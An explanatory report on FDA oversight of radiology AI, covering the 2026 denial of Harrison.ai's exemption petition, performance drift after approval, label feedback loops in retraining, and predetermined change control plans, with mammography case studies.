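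The Radiological Society of North America, with over 52,000 members, opposed the exemption. RSNA (2026) argued that radiology AI can fail without anyone noticing, because a missed finding does not look like a malfunction. It objected that physicians would have to rely on "trust in the developer rather than trust in the evidence". But it criticised the existing system for keeping models locked when controlled updates might preserve their accuracy. It wanted the FDA to require predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), which list future updates in advance. It also wanted makers and users to report problems directly to the agency, and practices to have access to detailed version histories and older versions.

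The National Center for Health Research, a non-profit think tank, brought the mammography studies into the debate with its *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026), which cited Fenton's 2007 study and the 2015 study by Lehman and colleagues. The Center argued that clinics had adopted CAD widely before there was good evidence that it helped patients, and that researchers discovered the extra recalls only afterwards. It opposed a broad exemption and wanted any exemption the FDA did allow to cover only clearly low-risk tools, with validation at several sites and enforceable monitoring.

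The Center also criticised the FDA's general criteria for exempting a device type. One criterion is whether the type has a significant history of false claims or inherent risks. The Center argued that this is often impossible to know, because reporting of harm is voluntary and there are few good studies of devices already on sale. The FDA's 2018 argument based on its lack of adverse event reports has the same weakness.

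### The refusal of 1 April 2026

The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026 in a 16-page letter to Rubrum Advising, which had filed it for Harrison.ai. Most of the more than 45 comments had opposed the petition, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

The FDA's central objection was that a finding of substantial equivalence applies only to the device under review and does not certify how the company developed it. The company may use quite different processes for its next device, and the data, clinical knowledge and method of establishing the correct answer for one use may not carry over to another. The FDA rejected the grouping of CADe, CADx and CADe/x for similar reasons, since testing whether software finds a lesion differs from testing how well it scores a lesion that a doctor has already found.

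The FDA supported this with its own files. Over several years, it had put on hold every 510(k) application under one CAD product code, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of those applicants already had a CAD clearance.

The petition had also left each maker to assess the risk of its own product and decide how much monitoring that risk required, and the FDA would have had no way to evaluate the plan. Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists would easily notice changes that made a device less safe. The FDA disagreed, because on a screening mammogram a doctor often cannot tell a true mark from a false one without a biopsy.

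In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, its response to the decision, Harrison.ai interpreted the holds differently, arguing that if every applicant runs into trouble, the FDA's demands deserve a closer look. It endorsed a public comment asking the agency to accept standalone tests as the main evidence in place of costly reader studies.

The holds support the FDA on the narrow point that an earlier clearance did not guarantee a sound application. They are weaker evidence of whether the products were unsafe, because a hold only means that the FDA wants more information before it decides. A better measure would be how often makers had to change a product, or narrow its use, before the FDA cleared it. Harrison.ai says the agency does not track this systematically and has urged it to start.

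Instead of the exemption, the FDA suggested that makers use PCCPs and discuss their plans with the agency before applying. Harrison.ai replied that PCCPs, as the FDA now runs them, do not address its main complaint, which is the amount of evidence needed to bring software that looks for many findings at once to the US market.

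## How a learned system's behaviour changes after approval

The FDA refused to let makers launch new CAD software without review, but that review covers only part of what can change. The tests behind an approval or clearance measure performance for one combination of software version, threshold, scanners, patients and clinicians. If any of these changes, performance in a clinic can differ from the results the FDA reviewed.

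### Who changes what

| Source of change | Who causes it | What alters | Who can see it | Does the approval evidence still apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Maker | Scores of individual cases, up or down | Maker, by running both versions on the same images | Only through a comparison of the two versions |
| Moved threshold | Maker, or a hospital if the product has settings | Number of marks, sensitivity and specificity | Whoever moves it, and readers who notice more or fewer marks | The AUC does; sensitivity, specificity and reader studies do not |
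| Local adaptation | Hospital, or the maker on its behalf | Scores or threshold at one site | That site and the maker | Only at sites that keep the original |
| Learning in use | Maker, by selling a model that learns from its users' cases | Any score, at any time | Nobody, unless someone keeps old copies to compare | Only to the version the maker tested |
| New scanners, scanner software or patients | Hospitals and scanner makers | The images, and through them the scores | Hospital, if the number of marks changes visibly | Only if the new images resemble those in the tests |
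| Clinicians' habits | Clinicians | What people do with the same marks | Researchers with records of later diagnoses | Standalone tests do; reader studies may not |

The last two rows describe drift, a change in performance while the model stays the same.

Users often cannot tell whether a system's performance has drifted or its software has been updated. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT* describes a hospital that twice checked its software for finding blood clots in the lungs. Sensitivity rose from 84.6% to 90.9% and specificity from 94.3% to 96.7%. The hospital's researchers suggested that the software might have adapted to feedback. But the software processed only 46 scans in the first check and 40 in the second, so chance could also explain the rise.

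Local adaptation changes a model for one hospital or scanner. It can be as simple as setting a separate threshold for each site, or it can involve retraining. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes a platform on which radiologists correct the software's output on new scans and the model retrains on the corrected cases almost immediately. The guide discourages retraining without this supervision. Even with supervision, the hospital soon has a model that no other site uses, so neither the approval tests nor other users' experience covers it.

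Software that keeps learning in use has some risks that locked software does not. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* warns of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model overwrites what it learned earlier and suddenly performs badly, and of data poisoning, in which an attacker supplies false cases for the model to learn from. Tampering with an image can make a locked model misread that image, but a poisoned model may go on to misread other patients' images.

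A CAD system's results can change while its software stays the same, because clinicians change how they respond to it. According to *From model failure to system harm*, clinicians accept fewer alerts as the alerts repeat, and doctors who use CAD in colonoscopy respond less to its prompts over a series of procedures. Radiologists who used mammography CAD also came to dismiss nearly all its marks. A reader study of a few sessions is too short to measure these changes.

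### A scanner that lowers every score

Suppose a program gives each mammogram a score and flags every score above 1.28. Scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 for women without cancer and mean 2 for women with cancer, and the standard deviation is 1 in both groups. The threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean for women without cancer, so the program flags about 10% of them and its specificity is about 90%. For women with cancer, the threshold is 0.72 standard deviations below the mean, so the program flags about 76% of them and its sensitivity is about 76%.

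The hospital then buys a new scanner whose images lower every score by 0.3. The mean score falls to -0.3 for cases without cancer and 1.7 for cases with cancer, while the threshold stays at 1.28. The threshold is now 1.58 standard deviations above the first mean and 0.42 below the second, so specificity rises to about 94% and sensitivity falls to about 66%.

The AUC, the chance that a random cancer scores higher than a random cancer-free case, stays the same because the scanner subtracts 0.3 from both scores, leaving their difference unchanged. That difference has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, so the AUC is Φ(2/√2), or about 0.92, where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. A test that reported only the AUC would not reveal that the program now misses ten more of every 100 cancers. Mixing images from both scanners in one test would barely help, since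 with half the cases from each, the AUC would be 0.919 instead of 0.921.

A different fault would have the opposite pattern. Suppose that the new images blur the signs of cancer, so that the mean score for cancers falls from 2 to 1.5 and the other scores stay put. For 10,000 women, 70 of them with cancer, the three situations compare as follows:

| | Original scanner | Every score 0.3 lower | Cancer scores 0.5 lower |
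|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity | 76% | 66% | 59% |
| Specificity | 90% | 94% | 90% |
| Cancers flagged | 53 | 46 | 41 |
| Share of women flagged | 10.5% | 6.1% | 10.4% |

The uniform shift changes the share of women flagged but not the AUC, and lowering the threshold to 0.98 would undo it completely. The blurred images lower the AUC but barely change the share flagged, because so few women have cancer. No threshold can restore the separation lost to blurring.

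Participants in the FDA's 1996 workshop also liked ROC analysis because it separated the assessment of a technology from questions of medical practice. But if a threshold built into the software no longer suits the images, that is a fault in the product.

A model's AUC can hold steady while its risk estimates become inaccurate. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model trained on 2016 and 2017 data over the following six years. Its AUC was 0.860 on the training data and averaged 0.875 afterwards, so it still ranked patients by risk as well as before. But its average daily error in predicting how many beds the hospital would need rose from 0.04 to 7.42.

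### Shifts in real screening programmes

In the London study *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 stored examinations. They then ran it for some weeks at 12 screening sites, where it processed new mammograms without affecting care. The AUC per breast was 0.98 in both settings. But the software would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

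The researchers had set the thresholds using images from about 2016, and the live test began in late 2023. After two weeks they raised the thresholds, aiming for a recall rate no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's. One service then just met the target, with a recall rate of 6.7% against the first reader's 4.7%. The other still missed it, at 10%. The test found only 73 cancers, too few to show how much the higher thresholds had reduced sensitivity.

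Part of the shift probably came from the X-ray machines. In the stored images, the software recalled 6.3% of women imaged on an older Hologic model and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer one. If the scores followed the bell curves in the example, an upward shift of 0.3 standard deviations would produce that increase. The women imaged on the two models may also have differed. Kelly and colleagues noted that human readers had become more specific since 2016, which makes recall harder to use as a benchmark.

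The same kind of shift made software miss more cancers in a Swiss study. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a program from iCAD, the company that now owns MammoReader and Second Look, on 22,673 mammograms from three manufacturers' machines. With the same threshold for all three, the software flagged 23.5% of women on the Siemens machine but only 5.0% on the Philips one. Its sensitivity was 90.5% on the Siemens and GE machines and 65.7% on the Philips. Radiologists reading without AI had done slightly better on the Philips images than on the Siemens ones, so the cancers in the Philips images were not unusually hard to see.

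An iCAD executive told Blum and colleagues that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. With a separate threshold for each machine, sensitivity on the Philips machine rose to 77.1%, as the software detected 4 of the 12 cancers it had missed there. The software no longer detected 2 cancers on the Siemens machine, and the share of all women flagged fell from 18.6% to 12.7%. Blum and colleagues concluded that hospitals might have to stop using AI with some machines. Their evidence is weak, because only 35 women imaged on the Philips machine had cancer, and they chose the thresholds on the same cases they used to measure the result.

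A mammography machine's software can change with much less notice than the machine itself. de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, found that an AI system's recall rate roughly tripled after an upgrade to the mammography equipment, so each software version needed its own threshold. The Scottish screening service in that study therefore paused all changes to its X-ray machines when it later tested AI on live cases, according to de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. The AI's maker had advised recalibrating the thresholds before the test, but the service had neither the time nor the necessary permissions. The AI recalled 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in the earlier test, possibly because the X-ray machine's software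 had changed in between.

A national programme cannot keep its scanners' software unchanged for years, as a study can for a few months. *Survey of image processing settings used for mammography systems* (Mackenzie, Loveland and van Engen, 2025) covered 497 British machines of seven models and found between two and seven software versions in use for each model. The company that sells the AI may not be the one that updates the X-ray machine, and the hospital may not know that the update can affect the AI.

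The effect of an imaging software upgrade on one model does not reliably predict its effect on another. In *The impact of updated imaging software*, Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025) trained several models to identify malignant breast lumps from ultrasound measurements of stiffness, then tested them on 385 patients whom doctors had measured with both the old and the new version of the ultrasound software. With the new version, the AUC rose from 0.902 to 0.941 for one model and from 0.872 to 0.934 for another, but fell from 0.894 to 0.847 for a third. The average stiffness reading also rose, from about 3 metres per second to nearly 5, so any threshold set on the old readings would need checking, even for the models that improved.

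Some changes cause failures that are easy to notice. At the Mayo Clinic, which runs 17 imaging algorithms of its own, technologists changed the label on one type of scan, and the software that depended on the label stopped running. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that another program kept crashing on images from new CT scanners, whose files were larger than any in its training data. Staff then did the work by hand, which took 44 minutes instead of 19. A program that flags 5% of women instead of 23.5% is harder to notice, because it still seems to be working.

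Drift is common but not inevitable. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study in several fields that found some decline over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but warns against applying that figure to medical products. It recommends finding the cause of a decline before retraining. If scores have shifted uniformly, a new threshold is enough, and retraining would raise doubts about the whole model.

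### Updates that fix some cases and break others

Retraining can still be worthwhile. In the hospital admissions study, retraining every six months raised the average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893. Retraining every three months did no better, at 0.892. But retraining raises the scores of some cases and lowers the scores of others.

In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara, the mammography program used in the MASAI trial, on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The AUC rose from 0.908 to 0.928. Of the 737 cancers that screening had found, version 1.7 gave its top risk score to 642 and version 2.1 to 689. With the newer version, 58 cancers moved up to the top score and 11 dropped out of it.

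The old version gave the top score to 90 of the 200 interval cancers, and the new version gave it to 89. Although the totals barely differ, 23 cancers moved up to the top score and 24 moved down from it, so almost a quarter of these women would have had a different result. For 20 of the 24 that moved down, both radiologists had read the mammogram as normal, so these were the women a warning could have helped most.

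The cancers gained and lost also differed in grade. Among invasive cancers found at screening, about half of those that moved up to the top score were grade 1, the least aggressive, while six of the ten that dropped out of it were grade 3, the most aggressive. Ten cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a regulator would want to know about them. The new version also gave the top score to 963 of the 3,071 women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, up from 774. Radiologists who saw the scores might have become more confident in those unnecessary recalls.

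Other updates have more clearly reduced one kind of error while increasing another. *Towards Automated Spine Fracture Detection on Whole-Body CT of Polytraumatized Patients* compared two versions of a program on 100 scans of badly injured patients. Sensitivity rose from 87% to 97%, but the number of scans with three or more false marks rose from 35 to 96. A lower threshold could produce this result as easily as a better model. The first version's false marks were mostly on the discs between the vertebrae, and the second's were mostly on features of the bone, so doctors who had learned to ignore marks on discs had to learn to recognise a different kind of false mark. An update can also reduce both kinds of error. *Evaluating the Impact of Sex-Specific Artificial Intelligence on Bone Metastasis Detection* reports that a new version of a bone scan program raised sensitivity from 81.1% to 85.8%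 and specificity by 1.7 percentage points to 81.3%.

Engineers call an update backward compatible if it keeps working where the old version worked. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, criticised the usual practice of judging updates by overall performance alone, because new errors can harm people and programs that rely on the old behaviour. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020) describes research in which a more accurate but less compatible model made the human and the AI perform worse as a team. A radiologist who has learned that the software never misses a certain kind of mass will look less hard for it. If the new version misses some of those masses, the radiologist may miss them too, even if the software finds more cancers overall.

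### Training on results that the software influenced

A maker that retrains its system on data from clinics needs labels showing which images contained cancer. Those labels come from clinical decisions, so clinicians' mistakes end up in the labels.

Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months and counted 2,001 cancers. The original screening had found 876, another 336 appeared between screenings, and the next screening found 789. A developer who used the original screening results as labels would therefore mark 1,125 of these 2,001 mammograms as normal. Google's system flagged about a quarter of the 1,125, or roughly 280. Retraining on those labels would penalise the model for each of these early warnings and teach it to give fewer of them.

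The labels used to train the first version contained only the radiologists' errors. Once radiologists read with the software, its errors enter the labels too. Suppose that it flags 76 of 100 cancers, and that radiologists who rely on it find all 76 but only 14 of the other 24. The remaining ten go into the database labelled normal. They are only 10% of all the cancers, but 42% of those the software missed. The next version, trained on these labels, learns to classify such cancers as normal. Radiologists then find fewer of them, and the labels get worse again.

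Following the women for longer corrects most of these labels, because a missed cancer is usually found eventually. But the training data are then more than three years old, and the scanners may have changed in the meantime. Waiting does not help in some fields. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* considers tests that predict whether a patient with a brain injury will recover. If doctors withdraw treatment because the test predicts a poor outcome, the outcome will be poor, and no later record will show that the prediction was wrong.

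Retraining a model on its own labels can raise its average accuracy while making a bias worse. In an experiment with small everyday pictures, *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) retrained a model 90 times as its training set grew from 50,000 to 500,000 images, many of them labelled by the model. The model increasingly labelled too many pictures as dogs, and this bias grew faster when the model supplied more of the labels. Accuracy still improved by 2.4% when the model labelled half of the new images and by 1.6% when it labelled 80%, because the benefit of the larger training set outweighed the bias.

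A model degrades much faster when it learns only from its own output. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained language models on real radiology reports and then trained each new generation only on reports written by the previous one. After four generations the vocabulary had shrunk from 12,078 words to about 200, and masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in a sample of the reports. The rate of false reassurance, meaning a reassuring report for a patient with a serious condition, tripled to 40%. This is a worst case, because hospital records still contain plenty of human writing. Mixing in real reports and filtering out poor ones preserved much of the variety, but generating more artificial reports did not.

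Feedback can also make a good model look bad. Suppose a program warns of dangerously low blood pressure and doctors prevent it with early treatment. The records then show a warning and no emergency, which looks like a false alarm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* calls such a model a victim of its own success. In a simulation in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, the measured AUC fell further as doctors acted on more warnings and their treatment worked better, although the model was as accurate as before. If the maker responded by retraining the model, it could remove the signals that made the warnings useful, a risk that *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* also raises.

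Test labels can have the same fault as training labels. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 secondary school students to look for arthritis on 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI model. When scored against labels from the database that had supplied the model's training data, the students were 60.4% accurate without the model and 65.3% accurate with it. Three doctors then relabelled the X-rays without seeing the old labels. Scored against the new labels, on the 27 images the doctors could classify clearly, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance. The doctors often disagreed with one another, so their labels are also uncertain. But if a test set takes its labels from clinics that already use the software, a new version can score well by repeating the old version's mistakes.

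## Predetermined change control plans

The FDA's main way of handling software that changes is to review some of the changes before the maker makes them. A maker can include a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in its application for a device, listing the updates it expects to make and the tests each one must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those updates without applying again. The agency therefore decides how the maker will judge future versions as well as whether the current one is good enough to sell, whereas its 1998 decision on ImageChecker covered only one version.

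### From discussion paper to statute

The FDA first proposed predetermined change control plans in its 2019 discussion paper on learned software. A maker would submit pre-specifications, describing what it intended to change, and an algorithm change protocol, describing how it would make and test each change. According to *Global Regulatory Frameworks for the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the FDA also wanted makers to take responsibility for how their software performed in real use, to report changes in performance and inputs, and to restart the approval process if the intended use changed. In January 2021 the agency published an action plan that promised guidance.

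Congress gave the plans an explicit legal basis on 29 December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A maker no longer needs a PMA supplement or a new 510(k) for a change that would otherwise require one, if the change is consistent with a plan that the FDA has approved or cleared. The device must keep its intended use, and a device sold under a 510(k) must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may require labelling that is updated as the device changes, performance requirements for each change, and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan. FDA staff explained in a webinar for industry (*Final Guidance*, 2025, transcript) that the section covers every type of device, not only software, and took effect without further rules.

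Section 515C also requires a competitor that names the device as its predicate to compare its own product with the version the FDA reviewed, not one the maker has since updated under the plan. Otherwise the competitor could claim equivalence to software the agency had never examined. An updated version becomes a valid predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later application.

The FDA published draft guidance on 3 April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), on 4 December 2024. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) found few differences between the two apart from the title, which now covered all AI and not just machine learning. The additions included advice on labelling and, as RAPS (2024) reported, a section on version control.

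The agency reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The new version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), keeps the same three-part plan. The agency may have reissued it for political reasons, since the December text took its definition of AI from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

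Separate guidance for all devices, with or without AI, has been in draft since August 2024, and Innolitics' *2024 Draft FDA Guidance* reproduces it. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, which covers the year that ended in September 2026, lists the final version. Device makers do not have to wait for the final version, because section 515C already applies to them.

### The three parts

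The December 2024 guidance divides a plan into a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The guidance is not binding, and makers can still apply for each change separately.

The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it, and how the device should perform afterwards. The FDA wants each plan to contain only a few changes, all specific enough to test. For example, "retrain the mass detector on new images from the same scanners, so that it makes fewer false marks and finds at least as many masses" would be closer to what the agency wants than "improve the algorithm", which would be too vague.

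A manufacturer may plan to retrain its model on new data from the same population and the same kind of input. It may also plan to accept images from other brands of scanner, make limited additions to the inputs, such as the patient's age, or adapt the device to a subgroup of the patients it already covers. The FDA's list of such changes is not exhaustive, but every change must keep the device within its intended use, and nearly always within its more detailed indications for use.

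The maker should state whether people or software will carry out each update. The FDA calls automatic updates by software "continuous learning." It will consider plans for such devices, but it regards them as more complex and suggests that makers limit how far automatic updates can go. It gives no examples of such limits and asks makers to discuss them with its staff before applying.

The plan should also specify whether an update will go to every copy of the device or differ between hospitals or patients. For local changes, the maker has to describe the conditions that justify them, and the label should reflect the version in use at each site. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for patients with a particular condition and releases the new model only at the sites concerned.

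The modification protocol describes how the maker will make and test each change. It first describes where new images will come from, who will label them and how the maker will keep test images away from its developers. If the maker plans to reuse test images, the protocol should explain how the maker will prevent developers from learning too much about them. It also identifies which parts of the model can change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain number of new cases or signs of drift.

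The maker chooses the tests' measures, statistical methods and pass marks in advance. It should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version, so that small losses in performance cannot add up unnoticed. If a version fails, the maker records the failure and does not release it. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

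In the last part of the protocol, the maker should set out how it will install the update, tell users about it and monitor the results. The FDA also suggests considering whether users can refuse an update and whether the maker can restore the previous version.

The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change alone, the effect of one change on another, and the cumulative effect of all the changes. Suppose a plan for mammography software allows both retraining and a new scanner. Each change may work well alone while the retrained model fails on the new scanner's images, a problem that separate assessments would miss.

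The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If the agency and the maker cannot resolve the plan's faults, the agency may authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan.

### What users learn, and what still needs an application

The label should state that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the maker should add a description of the change, the device's current performance, the data behind the change, and an explanation of how the maker informs users of updates. The label should leave out planned changes that the maker has not made yet, since readers might assume they already apply. The FDA also wants each device's public summary to include the planned changes, the test methods and the performance requirements, but makers can withhold trade secrets.

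A maker still needs a new application for a significant change that is not in the plan. It will probably need one for a listed change that it did not make in the way the protocol prescribes, and generally for a change to the plan itself. Selling a device that departs from its plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction. The guidance illustrates the boundary with hypothetical devices:

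| Device | Change that the plan covers | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable intensive-care patients | Retraining that reduces false alarms while sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original | A claim that the retrained model predicts instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion analysis for primary care | Use with more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification | Use with a thermal camera, or a version for patients |
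| Ventilator settings | Retraining at particular sites for patients with a certain condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| Feeding tube check on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detection of collapsed lungs, even with equal accuracy |

In the first example, the maker discovers the model's new ability while following its plan. The maker still has to apply to the FDA, because the agency has not reviewed any method for testing predictions.

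### ImageChecker under a plan

The FDA lists ImageChecker as having no authorised plan, and R2 filed a supplement for each change. If R2 had been able to submit a plan in December 1997 under today's guidance, it could have avoided some of them:

| Change | Could a plan have covered it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New detection software (1999 and 2000) | Yes | Same films and same purpose, with results that R2 could measure on stored cases |
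| Canon film digitiser (1999) | Yes | New source of the same input |
| GE and Siemens digital X-ray machines (2001 and 2005) | Not in 1997; Siemens perhaps later | R2 had no digital images with which to design a test |
| Circles around related marks (1999) and the SmartView display (2002) | Possibly | Stored cases cannot show how radiologists respond |
| New benefit claims (2000 and 2002) | No | New calculation, not a change to the device |
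| Use on diagnostic mammograms (2001) | No | New use, in women with symptoms or suspicious results |

R2 applied for its first software update soon after the approval, so it probably knew in December 1997 what it wanted to improve. It could have committed in a plan to versions that marked at least as many clusters and masses as the approved one, with no more false marks per image. The FDA's short descriptions of both updates are consistent with that standard, and a plan would have saved R2 the 201 days it spent waiting for decisions. But R2 tested version 2.2 on its 1998 trial cases, so it would have had to explain in the plan how it would keep its engineers from tuning the program to them.

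The same plan would not have allowed R2 to find more cancers by lowering the threshold, because false marks would have increased too. That restriction is sensible, since radiologists might take the marks less seriously if there were many more of them.

The digitiser is the easiest case, because R2 could scan the same films on both machines and compare the marks. The plan would have needed a minimum specification for the scanner, as in the smartphone example, and a required level of agreement between the two sets of marks. That level would have to be below 100%, because scanning a film twice on the same machine can produce different marks.

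No digital X-ray machines were on the US market in 1997, and because they replaced film altogether, they gave the software a new kind of input. By 2001 the FDA had reviewed the software with GE's machine. R2 could then have proposed a change control plan for other makers' machines, and Siemens' would have been an obvious candidate.

SmartView gave radiologists a closer look at the area under a mark without changing the marks. A test on stored cases would therefore have produced the same result with or without it, so the plan would have needed a test with radiologists. R2 would also have had to describe the feature before designing it. Even then, a display that helps a radiologist judge whether a finding is malignant might go beyond ImageChecker's intended use, which was to draw attention to overlooked areas. The circles were simpler, and R2 could have included them in the plan if it had thought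 of them in time.

A plan lets a maker update the label with results from the tests in its protocol, such as a new version's sensitivity. R2's benefit claims also depended on which old films it counted and which denominator it used. The FDA's guidance limits even smaller claims. In one example, ultrasound software already covers children, but its maker must apply before claiming better performance in some of them, unless the plan mentioned this claim. R2 could have fixed its formula in a plan and reported the result for each version, which would have ruled out its later switch to a smaller denominator.

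### The plans the FDA has authorised

The earliest known plan predates section 515C by almost three years. Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, was among the first products with one, according to DiMe's *Caption Health's Regulatory Journey*. RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN190040* dates its De Novo authorisation to 7 February 2020. Innolitics' *Caption Guidance* lists two more clearances, in April and September that year, so the plan presumably did not cover everything the maker wanted to change.

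The FDA has published more about the plan for another Caption Health product, which it authorised on 24 February 2023. The software estimates ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software*, the agency had already cleared the software, and only the plan was new. The company submitted no new performance tests. The review took 149 days, longer than either of R2's algorithm reviews, but it covers any number of updates.

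The plan allows Caption Health to train the software on more data, use additional ultrasound views, optimise the code and make it run faster. Each test must include a minimum share of new cases, and the company can use a test set for the same purpose only a limited number of times. The FDA did not publish either number.

The published pass marks are looser than the software's actual performance. Its typical error, measured against experts, must stay below 9.2 percentage points, but it was 7.2 points in the original test on 186 patients. An update with an error of 8.4 points would probably pass a test of the same size, although its error would be about a sixth larger than that of the version on sale. The software must also identify the right type of ultrasound clip with a sensitivity of at least 80%, while the original's sensitivity was more than 96%. The FDA published only the key criteria,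 so the full plan may also require a comparison with the previous version, which the later guidance recommends.

The FDA created a new class II device type for this software, and the Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026) added it to the regulations on 17 June 2026. The regulation legally requires makers of this type of device to document their planned changes and test methods, assess the risks, and include a version history in the labelling.

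One actual update was to Fibresolve, software that analyses patients for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, with no patient appearing in both the training and test data. It also had to do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. This standard is stricter than the published criteria for Caption's software.

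Few AI devices have a plan. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found plans for 43, or 5.4%, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. They dated the first plan to the third quarter of 2023, so they seem to have missed the earlier one for Caption's ejection fraction software.

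The review *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 170 devices of all kinds with plans by April 2026, including 34 radiology AI devices. Of the 34 radiology plans, 22 date from 2025, after the final guidance. Most of the 170 devices are probably not AI devices. In 2023, for example, the FDA issued guidance on plans for laboratory tests that show which drugs work against a microbe, so that makers could update the thresholds for interpreting results.

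The counts are uncertain because the FDA's records are inconsistent. For 9 of the 34 radiology devices, the review's researchers had to resolve conflicts between the public database and the individual summaries. In January 2025 the FDA cleared a newer version of Caption's guidance software and told the company by letter that the clearance included a plan, but the FDA's database entry for the device lists no authorised plan.

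The public can see only part of most plans. Dabek and colleagues found that 90% of the public documents listed the planned changes, 83% described the protocol and 72% covered the impact assessment. About three quarters explained how users would hear about updates, usually through the label or instructions, and only 18% of those mentioned release notes. A radiologist who does not reread the manual could easily miss a change. The radiology review scored the documents from 0 to 8 for completeness, with an average of 5. None disclosed continuous performance monitoring or how much drift would trigger retraining.

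No authorised device is publicly documented as learning continuously in use. According to *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on governing adaptive medical AI, devices on the market are generally locked after authorisation, and even changes within a plan require controlled validation. The FDA's summary for Caption's ejection fraction software rules out learning in the field and says the company intends to have only one version in the United States. Devices that learn continuously remain possible in principle, since FDA staff confirmed at the agency's webinar that the guidance applies to them. But *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that a plan does not give makers blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

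### Objections and replies

A plan could be so vague that the FDA authorises a general direction instead of a specific change. The agency can prevent this by demanding revisions, and it recommends a table linking each change to its own test. The first item in Caption's plan, "Training on additional data", leaves the choice of data mostly open, but the pass marks at least limit how badly the retrained model can perform. Because the public documents are incomplete, nobody outside the FDA can tell how many plans are that specific. The radiology review proposes that the agency make standard public reporting a condition of authorising a plan.

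A more serious concern is that the FDA does not examine the results of an update before its release. If the maker later applies for another change, it should summarise the updates it has made under the plan, but the FDA does not intend to review their adequacy again. Under such a plan, R2 alone would have decided that version 2.2 had passed. The agency has reason to be wary of this, because it cited problems with CAD makers' performance testing when it refused Harrison.ai's petition.

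Defenders of these plans can reply that the FDA agrees to the tests beforehand, so it can correct a poor design before anyone relies on it. The maker must also keep the results in its records, where inspectors can find them, and it cannot switch to a more flattering calculation afterwards, as R2 did. This is a good answer to objections about how the tests are designed, but not about how the maker carries them out. For example, if some test images have leaked into the training data, the maker's records may show a pass that an independent reviewer would have questioned.

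Any weakness in the original evidence also carries over to versions updated under a plan. Most updates will be tested on stored cases. ImageChecker remained accurate when it moved from such cases to clinics, but its benefit to patients was hard to find. A program could pass repeated updates without anyone checking again whether it helps its users. The FDA asks makers to consider whether database tests are enough or whether users need to try the new version, but it leaves the initial decision to them.

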